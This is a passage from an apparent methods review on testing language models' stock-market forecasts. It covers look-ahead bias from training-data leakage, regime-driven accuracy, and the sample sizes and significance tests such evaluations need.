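The easiest remedy is to hide which company the news is about. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced the company's name in each headline with the nonsense word "Blahblahblah". They also replaced abbreviations of the name and the names of up to 20 of the company's products, so that "iPhone" would not identify Apple. GPT-3.5 then labeled both versions of each headline, and Glasserman and Lin traded on each set of labels with a long-short portfolio like Lopez-Lira and Tang's, holding the stocks for one day.

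One set of headlines came from the web and covered companies of all sizes. The other came from Thomson Reuters and covered only S&P 500 companies. The table shows average daily returns in basis points, before trading costs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if masking had no effect.

| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Before the cutoff (2015 to September 2021) | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
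| Thomson Reuters | Before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Web | After the cutoff (October 2021 to 2022) | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | After the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Masking company names raised profits before the cutoff. Recall of next-day returns would have had the opposite effect, because it could help only with the original headlines. Glasserman and Lin conclude that company names distract the model, because information about a company from its training data interferes with how it classifies the headline. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled Pfizer's $160 billion offer for Allergan as bad news for Allergan, but as good news when the name was removed. Allergan's stock rose 6% at first, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. GPT-3.5 may have drawn on training data about the collapse, which would have skewed its forecast of the next day's return.

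The comparison measures only the net effect of masking, so the model's memory may have helped considerably before the cutoff, as long as distraction hurt even more.

Higher profit also didn't mean higher accuracy. Glasserman and Lin's counts for the Thomson Reuters headlines imply that, before the cutoff, GPT-3.5's "good" and "bad" labels matched the stock's direction 51.3% of the time with the original headlines and 49.7% with the masked ones. After the cutoff, the figures were 53.8% and 49.6%. Masking therefore reduced accuracy more in the period when the outcomes could not have been in the model's training data. It probably removed useful information about the companies that a forecaster at the time could also have had.

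Masking is also hard to do thoroughly. Glasserman and Lin's program removed "Microsoft" and "Xbox" from one headline but left in *Halo Infinite*, the name of a Microsoft game. In merger news, it hid one company's name and left the other's. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models can reconstruct names and dates from very little context. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models picked the masked company out of four candidates in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%.

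### Masking a chart

To mask a chart, a researcher has to remove the ticker and the date and rescale the prices. A share price of about 1,500 yuan suggests the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, for years the most expensive stock on the mainland Chinese exchanges. Dividing every price by the first one and multiplying by 100 hides the price level but preserves every percentage change. Trading volume needs similar rescaling because it is a clue to the company's size.

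Masking leaves the shape of the chart, and a model may recognize a famous shape. Very few stocks have risen 318% in a day, as Kodak did. An index is probably easier to recognize than a stock, because the model has only one price history to match. The S&P 500 lost about a third of its value in five weeks in early 2020, and the CSI 300 gained 24% between September 9 and November 15, 2024.

Models seem to recognize less dramatic price histories only rarely. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the tickers of CSI 300 stocks with labels such as "asset_0006" and the dates with day numbers. They asked ten models to identify the stock and date in 200 masked cases, all presented as numbers rather than chart images. The best model's first guess at the stock was right 3.0% of the time, and its best five guesses included the right stock 10.2% of the time. Random guessing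 among 300 stocks would give 0.3% and 1.7%, so the models picked up some clues, possibly from the original price levels, which the masked data seem to have kept. But to recall an outcome, a model needs both the stock and the date. No model had the stock among its five guesses and the date within seven trading days in more than 1.5% of cases.

Zhu and colleagues also compared trading with and without the mask. When Step-3.5-Flash received a list of stocks without price data, it bought some of them if it saw real tickers and kept its money in cash if it saw only labels. Three other models received price data and traded in ten periods of about 43 trading days. Their median returns were 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points lower with the mask. Memory could explain the lower returns, but so could the loss of legitimate knowledge. The mask made little difference to Step-3.5-Flash once the model had price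 data. Its median return was 0.28 percentage points higher with the mask when it looked up the data itself, and 0.15 points lower when it received a fixed table.

### Testing only after the cutoff

A model can't have memorized events from after its training data end, so a test on later dates needs no masking. But the time between the cutoff and the present is short, and it starts again with every new model. To compare several models on the same dates, a researcher has to begin after the latest cutoff.

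Only the last of Zhu and colleagues' ten short test periods, from February 2 to April 10, 2026, was entirely after Step-3.5-Flash's cutoff. The CSI 300 rose 0.66% in that period, while its returns in the other nine ranged from −6.5% to +24.3%. A test confined to the last period would cover one quiet market. At a horizon of 30 trading days, it would also allow only one forecast date without overlapping forecasts.

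The announced cutoff may not be exact either. Developers often train a model further on newer examples after the main phase, and they may update it without changing its name. Documents in the training data can carry the wrong date. A commercial model may also search the web while it answers. A careful researcher would therefore leave a gap of some months between the cutoff and the test period, and ask the model about facts from that gap to check that it doesn't know them.

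Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, measured leakage by comparing the same models' performance before and after the cutoff. He chose two six-month periods in which a portfolio of five large US technology stocks (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla) gained almost the same amount, 25.32% from April to September 2021 and 24.75% from July to December 2024. At the start of each month, a trading program built on each model decided how much of each stock to hold. The table shows the program's return minus the return from simply holding the five stocks, in percentage points.

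| Model or strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.81 | −3.42 | −17.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.27 | +4.02 | −15.25 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.73 | −1.04 | −21.77 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.25 | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.44 | +3.29 | +0.85 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.02 | +7.32 | +1.30 |
| Buying recent winners | +7.96 | +5.75 | −2.21 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.62 | −15.40 | −10.78 |
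| Random trading | −13.89 | −24.19 | −10.30 |

The three ordinary models did far better in 2021, which was within their training data, than in 2024, as we would expect from leakage. But random trading and buying recent losers also did about 10 points worse in 2024, and neither relies on memory. Although overall returns were similar in the two periods, the second was harder for some strategies, which could account for much of the models' decline. Each period also contained only six monthly decisions about five stocks. The results suggest leakage but don't reliably measure its effect.

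The commercial Pitinf models have a cutoff of January 2020, so both periods were new to them. Their results were stable, although Pitinf-Small's return was so close to that of holding the stocks that it may have done little else. Benhenda also argues that memorization harms larger ordinary models more than smaller ones. DeepSeek's results fit this claim, but the larger Llama model lost less than the smaller one and beat it in 2024. DeepSeek's cutoff is July 2024, so its training data may include the first weeks of the second period.

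### Models trained only on text up to a date

A model whose training data end in 2009 can forecast 2010 returns without leakage, and a series of models with yearly cutoffs allows a test over many years. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built such a series, ChronoGPT-Instruct, with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024.

Leakage can enter at two stages of training. The model first learns from ordinary text, and developers can leave out anything dated after the cutoff. It then learns to follow instructions from sample questions and answers, which can contain later information because newer models wrote many of them. He et al. used GPT-4.1 to screen these samples and kept only those it classified, with full confidence, as containing nothing from after 1999. They then tested the models by having them complete sentences about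 US presidents and major events. The models correctly completed 143 of 163 prompts about the period before their cutoffs and none about the period after. This test would detect widespread leakage but would miss a few misdated articles about one company.

He and colleagues then had the ChronoGPT-Instruct models label company headlines from January 2007 to July 2023, always using the version from the year before. A portfolio that traded on the labels had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 for the ordinary model Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat and 1.76 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Dividing 0.95 by 1.76, they conclude that at least 54% of the predictability remains without leakage. But the result of this division also depends on how well each model interprets headlines. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which was also trained on later data, had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.38, and dividing by that would give 250%.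 Comparing versions of ChronoGPT-Instruct is more informative. Later versions, whose training data covered what happened after the headlines, did not consistently beat the version from the year before.

An early cutoff produces a weaker model. The ChronoGPT models were trained on about 70 billion tokens, compared with 2.2 trillion for Qwen. On general instructions, an automatic judge rated the best ChronoGPT-Instruct model's answers above Qwen's only 17% of the time.

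Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each learned from about 100 billion tokens of web text, sorted by the date a web crawler collected each page. For the second stage of training, a newer model turned each year's documents into question-and-answer pairs. Yan and colleagues kept a pair only if its words came from the document or from a list of function words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, so that the newer model could not add later facts.

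The models labeled 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024, each for one company on one day, as good, bad or neutral for the stock. The table shows how many basis points higher the next day's return was when the label was one standard deviation higher.

| Model | Training data include later years? | Effect on next-day return |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, version from the year before | No | 28.3 |
| DatedGPT, 2024 version for all headlines | Yes | 33.0 |
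| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Yes, for most headlines | 29.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | Yes, for most headlines | 26.1 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct, version from the year before | No | 5.8 |

DatedGPT did almost as well as the larger Llama model without any knowledge of the future. This is good evidence that news labels can predict the returns of individual stocks without leakage. ChronoGPT-Instruct scored low on the same headlines, which suggests that a model may fail such a test because it understands text poorly, even when the news contains useful information.

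The comparison between the two DatedGPT rows is the best guide to the size of the leakage, since the models have the same design. Knowledge of later years raised the effect from 28.3 to at most 33.0, if the 2024 version is not simply a better reader. Yan and colleagues emphasize a much larger figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. With F for the label from the earlier version and B for the label from the 2024 version, they estimate

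r = company and date effects + β₁·F + β₂·(B − F) + error,

and treat a positive β₂ as the contribution of leakage. But β₂ is just the weight on the 2024 version's label when the earlier label is also available. Two models that make different mistakes would both get a positive weight even if neither knew the future. A useful control would be to compare two versions that both predate the headlines, such as the 2013 and 2018 versions on news from 2019. If β₂ were about as large there, the premium would not be a sign of leakage.

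The 28.3 basis point estimate also doesn't show whether the labels predict the direction of an index, because the date effects remove the market's overall movement. Even for single stocks, the implied accuracy is modest. If returns vary as much as in Gao and colleagues' sample, the correlation between labels and returns is about 0.07, which corresponds to predicting the direction correctly about 52% of the time. The portfolio based on DatedGPT's labels had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20, but that is before trading costs, and the portfolio gives small companies the same weight as large ones. We also can't assume that leakage is equally small in frontier models, which are far larger and remember more.

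*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) shows that more training can recover some of the lost ability. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and comprehension, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT and 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. They also used embeddings of company news to form monthly portfolios from 2014 to May 2020. The versions without later knowledge did about as well as the final version, which had that knowledge. A remembered outcome may affect embeddings less than labels, since a separate model links the embeddings to returns.

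All three series are text models trained mainly on English, so they can't yet be used to test forecasts from price charts and are of little use for testing forecasts from Chinese news.

### Correcting an existing model's outputs

Training a frontier model again for every year would be extremely expensive, and there may not be enough old text to do it. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, instead change the scores that a large model gives to each possible next token. They fine-tune one small model on the information to be forgotten and another on information to be kept. For each token, the corrected score is

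corrected score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score),

where α sets the strength of the correction. A token that the forget model favors more than the keep model becomes less likely.

Suppose someone asks which company Microsoft might buy, and the large model has memorized that Microsoft bought Activision Blizzard. It gives Activision a score of 5 and another plausible target a score of 4, which makes Activision e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. If the forget model gives Activision a 3, the keep model gives it a 1, and both give the other company the same score, then with α = 1 Activision's score falls by 2, to 3. Activision is now about 0.37 times as likely as the other company.

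Merchant and Levy tested this correction on 41 large mergers that Gemma 3 27B had memorized and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B mostly had not. They told the large model that it was the end of the year before the deal and asked for two or three companies the buyer might consider acquiring. With the correction, the model named the actual target significantly less often, and its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 77.9% to 77.6%.

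Some of these mergers may have been easy to guess in advance, so even a model with an earlier cutoff might have named the target fairly often. The corrected model names the target less often, but without such a model for comparison, we can't tell whether the correction removed too little or too much.

Their other financial test asked Gemma to pick airline stocks. The forget model was trained on information about Southwest and United from 2014–2016, and the keep model on information about the same airlines from 2022–2024. The correction changed the picks, but it suppressed old information in favor of new, which is the opposite of what a historical test needs. Neither experiment measured whether the correction reduced leakage in return forecasts.

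The method also requires access to the large model's token scores, which many commercial services restrict, and it is sensitive to formatting. If the large model is about to write a company's name while one of the small models scores the ticker symbol higher, the gap between the small models' scores may reflect a difference in format rather than knowledge.

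## Market regime: how a rising or falling market imitates skill

A model that has memorized nothing about the test period can still look skillful if the market moves the way the model usually predicts. A market regime is a period when the market behaves in one way, such as rising, falling or moving sideways. Many tests cover only one or two regimes.

### What a constant leaning scores

A model with no skill that predicts "up" 70% of the time, about as often as three frontier models predicted gains in the test by Guo and colleagues, will tend to be right more often in a rising market than in a falling one. If prices rise on 55% of days, the model's expected accuracy is 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 52%. If they rise on 45% of days, it is 48%.

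With p for the share of rises and u for the share of "up" calls, the formula for chance agreement can also be written as

a0 = ½ + 2(p − ½)(u − ½).

A tendency to predict rises or falls therefore raises accuracy when the market mostly moves in that direction and lowers it when the market mostly moves the other way. It has no effect if rises and falls are equally common.

The S&P 500 rose on 53.7% of days from 1951 to 2024, according to Crestmont Research's *Percentage Positive and Negative Days Across Various Periods* (2025), but the share varies a lot from year to year. The last two columns show the expected accuracy of two models without skill.

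| Year | Days on which the S&P 500 rose | Says "up" on 70% of days | Says "up" on 30% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 43.0% | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| 2023 | 54.8% | 51.9% | 48.1% |
| 2024 | 56.7% | 52.7% | 47.3% |

The bearish model would beat the bullish one by more than five points in a 2022 test and lose to it by about as much in a 2024 test. By comparison, most models in the chart test by Hu and colleagues scored less than two points above chance agreement.

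### The same dates in two markets

The S&P 500 and the CSI 300 have not always been in the same regime. The returns below include dividends and come from S&P Global's *U.S. Equities Market Attributes December 2025* and from ChinaAMC (2026), which runs a fund that tracks the CSI 300.

| Year | S&P 500 | CSI 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −18.11% | −19.84% |
| 2023 | +26.29% | −9.14% |
| 2024 | +25.02% | +18.24% |
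| 2025 | +17.88% | +20.98% |

Both indices also rose in early 2026. The CSI 300 had returned 6.17% by the end of May, according to ChinaAMC. Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *SPX Volatility Study* (2026) puts the S&P 500's gain by mid-June between 8.12% and 13.78%.

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on which market it is tested on, as 2023 shows. If each index's returns were normally distributed, with a mean based on its actual return that year and its long-run volatility, the S&P 500 would rise over about 70% of 30-day periods and the CSI 300 over about 45%. A model that randomly said "up" 70% of the time would be right about 58% of the time on the S&P 500 and 48% on the CSI 300. Someone comparing the two results might conclude that the model understood American markets better than Chinese ones.

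Part of the difference is permanent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Index Investment Tools*, found that from 2005 to 2024 the S&P 500 price index returned 8.22% a year with a volatility of 15.00%, and the CSI 300 price index returned 7.09% with a volatility of 27.73%. The returns are similar, but the CSI 300's larger swings more often outweigh its upward drift. If returns are again assumed to be normally distributed, the S&P 500 rises over about 57% of 30-day periods and the CSI 300 over about 53%. Always predicting "up" is therefore a stronger benchmark for the S&P 500, even when neither market is in an unusual regime.

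The gap is similar but smaller for the individual stocks in the 2023–2024 test by Hu and colleagues, where 48.0% of the CSI 300 cases rose, compared with 53.7% of the S&P 500 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted "up" for only 27% of its CSI 300 cases, which gave it a chance agreement of 50.9%. With the same share of "up" predictions on the S&P 500 stocks, its chance agreement would have been 48.3%.

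A model's leaning can differ between markets. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted "up" for 47% of the CSI 300 cases and 60% of the S&P 500 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 43% and 56%. This is probably because more of the S&P 500 charts showed a rising trend, since Wang found that VLMs follow trends. A model that follows trends adapts to a regime once it is under way, but predicts the wrong direction when the regime changes.

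### Bull days and bear days

Hu and colleagues also split their results by regime, counting a day as a bull market if more than 70% of the stocks rose and as a bear market if more than 70% fell. Of the 2,717 days, 20.5% were bull days, 11.4% were bear days and 68.1% were neither. On the days that were neither, the models' accuracy was between 50.9% and 52.6%. Accuracy differed much more between models on bull and bear days, and every model did better on bear days. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models are better at identifying downside risks than at capturing gains.

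A bias towards predicting "down" could produce the same pattern. Six of the seven VLMs predicted a rise for fewer than half of the CSI 300 cases. A model without skill that predicted "up" as rarely as Haiku would be right 64% of the time if 80% of stocks fell, and 36% of the time if 80% rose.

The effect is this strong only if the regimes are defined by the 30-day returns that the models were forecasting. Hu and colleagues describe the regimes by a single day's moves, which are a small part of a 30-day return, so a model's leaning toward "up" or "down" would explain less. It also can't explain why GPT-5 mini did better on bear days, since that model predicted "up" in 53% of cases.

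There are very few extreme days, though. Most of the models made their CSI 300 forecasts on about 16 dates. If those dates resemble the whole period, about three were bull days and two were bear days. Qwen had only about eight dates, and none was a bull day. That would happen by chance about 16% of the time. Hu and colleagues give Qwen's bull-market performance as zero, but the value is actually missing because it had no bull days to forecast.

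A forecaster could not use this breakdown, because nobody looking at the charts knows whether most stocks are about to rise or fall. For the same reason, investors could not follow Hu and colleagues' suggestion to choose a model to suit market conditions, and an investor who did know that a bear market was coming would not need a model.

The same problem affects their results for extreme stocks, those that rose or fell on more than 70% of days in the test period. Haiku, which predicted "up" least often of all the models, was best at identifying the falling stocks, and GPT-5 mini, which predicted it most often, was best at identifying the rising ones. XGBoost predicted "up" in only 31% of cases and had the lowest accuracy on rising stocks, at 43.8%.

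Hu and colleagues do measure each model's leaning. Their bias score is the share of "up" calls minus the share of "down" calls, less the same difference for the actual outcomes. If every forecast and outcome is one or the other, this simplifies to

bias = 2(u − p).

Haiku scores about −0.43, which falls in the "strongly biased" category. But if only 30% of the stocks had risen, the same calls would have scored −0.07, or "slightly biased". The score measures how well a model's tendency to predict "up" or "down" fits one particular market. A model that guesses at random but predicts "up" as often as stocks rise gets a perfect score of zero.

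### Two decades of trading

The obvious remedy is a test long enough to include several market regimes. FinMem and FinAgent, two LLM-based trading programs, have been tested this way. They decide when to buy and sell individual stocks, so their results are for trading portfolios, not index forecasts.

FinMem reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023, using GPT-4. Over the same period, the program's ratio was 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. A later backtest covered 2004 to 2024 and more than 100 stocks. It drew them from the S&P 500's membership at the time, including companies since delisted, to avoid favoring companies already known to have succeeded. The table gives Sharpe ratios for three ways of choosing the stocks.

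| Stocks chosen | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Recent winners | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Low volatility | 0.70 | −0.23 | 0.24 |

FinAgent earned 13.95% a year on the recent winners, against 9.92% for buy and hold. Its returns also varied less, yet its Sharpe ratio was lower. This can happen if the figures are averages over many separate test periods, because a few very profitable periods can raise the average return without raising the average Sharpe ratio much. The underlying models' training data probably covered much of the period, which should have helped both programs.

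The backtest also classified calendar years as bull markets if the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, bear markets if it lost at least 20%, and sideways markets otherwise. Buy and hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61 in bull years and −0.28 in bear years, compared with 0.12 and −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.19 and −0.97 for FinMem. The usual reading is that the programs were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

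The programs must have chosen poor times to buy and sell, or lost too much to trading costs. Caution alone would not lower their Sharpe ratios, because a trader who always keeps half the money in cash earns half the excess return with half the variability. A constant bullish or bearish leaning should help in one of the two regimes, so it would not explain poor results in both.

However, the result for falling markets is weak evidence. The S&P 500 lost 19.44% in 2022 before dividends, according to S&P Global, so that year just misses the threshold for a bear year and counts as sideways. This probably leaves 2008 as the only bear year in the two-decade sample.

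### Are indices easier to forecast than stocks?

Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*, report some of the highest accuracies for stock indices. Their system, also called Analytica, starts from a claim such as "the best strategy for Nvidia over the next year is to go long", meaning to buy. It breaks the claim into a tree of smaller claims and has LLM agents research the ones at the bottom, giving each a score between 0 and 1. It then works back up the tree. In the best-performing version, each claim's score is a weighted sum of the scores below it plus a constant:

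score = β₀ + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + …

In the financial tasks, OpenAI's o3 had to choose whether to buy an asset or bet against it over one year. Its training data end on June 1, 2024, and the outcomes came later. The search tool also returned only pages published before the cutoff, so leakage is unlikely to explain the results.

The best versions were right on 81% to 83% of the 178 index tasks, 75% to 77% of the 107 fund tasks and about 66% of the 172 stock tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that indices and funds are easier because they have good historical data and established methods of analysis.

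The market's upward drift is a simpler explanation. World shares returned 17.49% in 2024 and 22.34% in 2025 (MSCI, 2026). In a rising market, most indices rise because the good and bad luck of individual companies largely cancels out, but many single stocks still fall. In each of those years, 10 of the S&P 500's 11 sectors gained, according to S&P Global. About 66% of the index's stocks gained in 2024 and 61% in 2025. Always answering "long" on those stocks would have scored about as well as the best version of Analytica did on its own list of large companies.

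Cheng and colleagues compare their system with random guessing but not with always saying "long". The market's upward drift could even explain why Analytica improved on its starting point, an o3 agent with basic web search. The table compares the actual results with those of an unskilled guesser who says "long" at different rates, assuming that 85% of the indices and 65% of the stocks rose.

| | Indices | Stocks |
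|---|---|---|
| Basic search | 61.2% | 56.4% |
| No skill, says "long" 66% of the time | 61.2% | 54.8% |
| Basic search with Analytica | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| No skill, says "long" 95% of the time | 81.5% | 63.5% |

A change in how often Analytica calls "long" could by itself produce the reported accuracies. This does not prove that Analytica lacks skill, because the base rates and the shares of "long" calls are guesses chosen to fit those accuracies.

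Analytica could also plausibly cause such a change, because its weighted sums average out random variation in the agents' scores. Suppose the scores for "long" are normally distributed around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.24, and the system predicts "long" when the score is above 0.5. It will then predict "long" about 66% of the time. If averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.06, it will predict "long" about 95% of the time, even though it is no better at identifying which indices will rise.

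On 223 questions from prediction markets, such as who would win an election, Analytica raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Deep Research agent from 46.6% to 63.7%. Stock market drift can't account for that gain, so the method may well improve some forecasts. Currencies would be a good control for drift because one currency in a pair rises only when the other falls. The best version of Analytica was right on 75% of the currency tasks, but there were only 16 of them.

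Cheng and colleagues could largely settle the matter by publishing how many of the 178 indices rose and how often each version said "long".

### Separating skill from a leaning

Reporting each regime separately is useful if the report also gives each regime's base rate and share of "up" calls. To learn when a model is worth using, a researcher should define the regimes by what was known on the forecast date, such as the index's return over the previous six months. Such a split can also reveal real differences. For example, Chen, Tang and colleagues found that good news was more strongly related to the next month's return when the economy was weak.

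Balancing the labels means testing on equal numbers of rises and falls, so a model that always predicts the same direction scores 50%. Balanced accuracy has the same effect without discarding cases. Because the test cases are selected by outcome, accuracy on a balanced test doesn't measure how often the model would be right for an investor in practice, but it allows a fairer comparison between models.

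Subtracting chance agreement also removes the effect of a model's constant bias toward "up" or "down", but not of a bias that changes from date to date. Suppose a test has two dates with equally many stocks. On the first, 60% of stocks rise and the model predicts "up" for a random 70%. On the second, 40% rise and it predicts "up" for a random 30%. Overall, half the stocks rise and half the predictions are "up", so chance agreement is 50%. But the model is right 54% of the time, even though it cannot tell one stock from another.

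The general relation, for dates with equal numbers of stocks, is

accuracy − a0 = 2 × (average covariance of calls and outcomes within dates) + 2 × (covariance of u and p across dates).

The first term measures whether the model can pick stocks, and the second measures whether it says "up" more often when the market is about to rise. In the example, the whole four-point margin comes from the second term and depends on two market moves. Computing chance agreement separately for each date and then averaging isolates the first term. With as few dates as in the test by Hu and colleagues, even a margin that looks real could come from a few lucky changes in how often the model says "up".

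As a further check, the table compares how often the model predicted "up" for cases that then rose with how often it did so for cases that did not. The rates are calculated from the counts in the same study.

| Model | Stocks | "Up" calls among rises | "Up" calls among non-rises | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CSI 300 | 35.6% | 28.7% | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CSI 300 | 45.0% | 40.7% | 4.3 |
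| Qwen | CSI 300 | 44.8% | 41.8% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CSI 300 | 48.0% | 45.9% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | S&P 500 | 57.2% | 55.5% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | S&P 500 | 60.6% | 59.3% | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | CSI 300 | 27.2% | 26.1% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | CSI 300 | 52.6% | 53.2% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | CSI 300 | 42.7% | 44.4% | −1.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted a rise 13 percentage points more often for American stocks than for Chinese ones, but within the S&P 500 it predicted a rise almost as often for stocks that didn't rise as for stocks that did. Sonnet again did not follow this pattern.

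A researcher can also test the leaning without waiting for outcomes by inverting each price history, so that every rise becomes a fall of the same proportion. A model that predicts "up" for 70% of the original charts and 70% of the inverted ones has a fixed leaning. If the share of "up" predictions drops from 70% to 30%, the model is responding to the chart, although it may only be following the trend.

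## Small samples, dependent observations and repeated tries

Even when the benchmark is fair, luck can raise or lower a model's score by several points. The size of this error depends on the number of independent forecasts, which is often much smaller than the total number of forecasts.

### How many days a test needs

Score each forecast 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's true accuracy is a and the n forecasts are independent, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

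√(a(1 − a) / n),

or about 0.5/√n when a is near 50%. Over 250 days this is 3.2 percentage points. The measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one in about 95% of tests, so a result differs significantly from 50% at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors away.

A skilled model can still miss that threshold through bad luck. For it to pass in 80% of tests (80% power), its true accuracy has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. The smallest edge over 50% that a test can reliably detect is therefore

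d = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n = 1.40/√n, which gives n = (1.40/d)².

Detecting a true accuracy of 52% with 80% power takes about 4,900 trading days, or some 19 years. An accuracy of 55% takes about 780 days, or three years, and 50.8% takes about 30,000 days. At 50.8%, a test of 14,500 days would reach significance only about half the time.

| Trading days | Standard error (points) | 95% interval if the model scores 55% | True accuracy detectable with 80% power |
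|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 | 42.4% to 67.6% | 68% |
| 125 | 4.5 | 46.3% to 63.7% | 63% |
| 250 | 3.2 | 48.8% to 61.2% | 59% |
| 780 | 1.8 | 51.5% to 58.5% | 55% |
| 4,900 | 0.7 | 53.6% to 56.4% | 52% |

Many tests are at the short end of this table. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, list the periods and stocks that earlier studies of LLM trading programs used. TradingAgents covered three months and three stocks, FinMem six months and five stocks, and FinAgent six months and six stocks. The longest test on the list covered two years.

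When a model is compared with "always up" instead of a coin flip, only the days on which the two disagree count, which is the idea behind McNemar's test. In the invented example of 250 days, the model predicted "down" on 75 days and was right on 35 of them, while "always up" was right on the other 40. The standard error of this 5-day difference is √75, or about 9 days, so the model would have needed to be right on about 46 of the 75 days to be significantly better.

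Long horizons leave even fewer disagreements. In *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, Cheung (2026) studied TimesFM, a forecasting model trained on time series rather than text. An early fine-tuned version had seemed to predict stock direction with 77.8% accuracy, but the test had only about 45 cases, so the standard error was about 6 points. When Cheung recreated the test on a full set of stocks, the model was 62.6% accurate at a horizon of 128 trading days, while always predicting a rise was 70.4% accurate.

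Cheung then ran a stricter test on S&P 500 stocks that the model had not been trained on, using 128-day windows that did not overlap. In the three test periods, the model's predictions differed from the constant guess only 5, 5 and 20 times. With five differing predictions, even a 5–0 result has a p-value of 6%, so no outcome could have been significant. Cheung therefore does not claim significance at the 128-day horizon.

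### The Pesaran-Timmermann test

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, proposed the standard test of whether a model's calls are related to the outcomes at all. It compares accuracy with chance agreement (a0). The documentation of statsmodels, a statistics library for the programming language Python, gives the formula as

S = (accuracy − a0) / √(v − w),

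v = a0(1 − a0) / n,

w = [(2p − 1)²·u(1 − u) + (2u − 1)²·p(1 − p)] / n.

As before, p is the share of rises and u is the share of "up" calls. The term v is the variance that accuracy would have if a0 were a fixed number, and w corrects for estimating a0 from the same data. If the forecasts have no skill, S approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

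Multiplying everything out gives a simpler form:

S = (accuracy − a0) / (2√(p(1 − p)·u(1 − u) / n)).

S equals √n times the correlation between calls and outcomes, with each coded as 1 or 0. In the invented example, accuracy is 52.0%, a0 is 51.6% and the denominator is 2.9 percentage points, so S is 0.14. The model was correct on 130 days. With the same number of rises and "up" calls, it would have needed 144 correct days to reach significance.

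The test ignores the size of errors. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* illustrates this with two artificial sets of 100 forecasts. One had a mean squared error of 11 and an S of 0.75. The other had a mean squared error of 44,558 and an S of 10.05, the value for getting every direction right.

On the chart test by Hu and colleagues, the formula gives S = 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the CSI 300 stocks. If the 3,272 forecasts were independent, as the formula assumes, luck would produce a result that extreme about once in 37,000 tests.

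### Many stocks on few dates

Hu and colleagues don't state how many forecast dates each model had, but readers can infer the number from their IC table, which gives the share of dates on which each model's IC was significant. Haiku's share is 0.813, or 13/16, and Sonnet's is 0.545, or 6/11. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share on the S&P 500 stocks is 0.471, or 8/17. These denominators fit the other figures. Dividing Haiku's 4,775 forecasts by 16 dates, or Sonnet's 3,272 by 11, gives about 298 stocks per date, just under the 300 in the index. Two years of trading contain 16 or 17 periods of 30 trading days.

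If the market falls sharply after one of these dates, most "up" calls for that date fail together. Suppose a test covers m stocks on each date, and whether the model is right about one stock has a correlation of ρ with whether it is right about another on the same date. The variance of the measured accuracy is then larger than for independent forecasts by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

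With m = 298 stocks per date and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 60.4. The 4,775 forecasts are therefore equivalent to about 79 independent ones, and the standard error of accuracy is about 5.6 percentage points instead of 0.7. The effective sample size would be 74 with 50 stocks per date and 80 with an unlimited number, so adding stocks would hardly help. Adding dates would increase it in proportion to their number.

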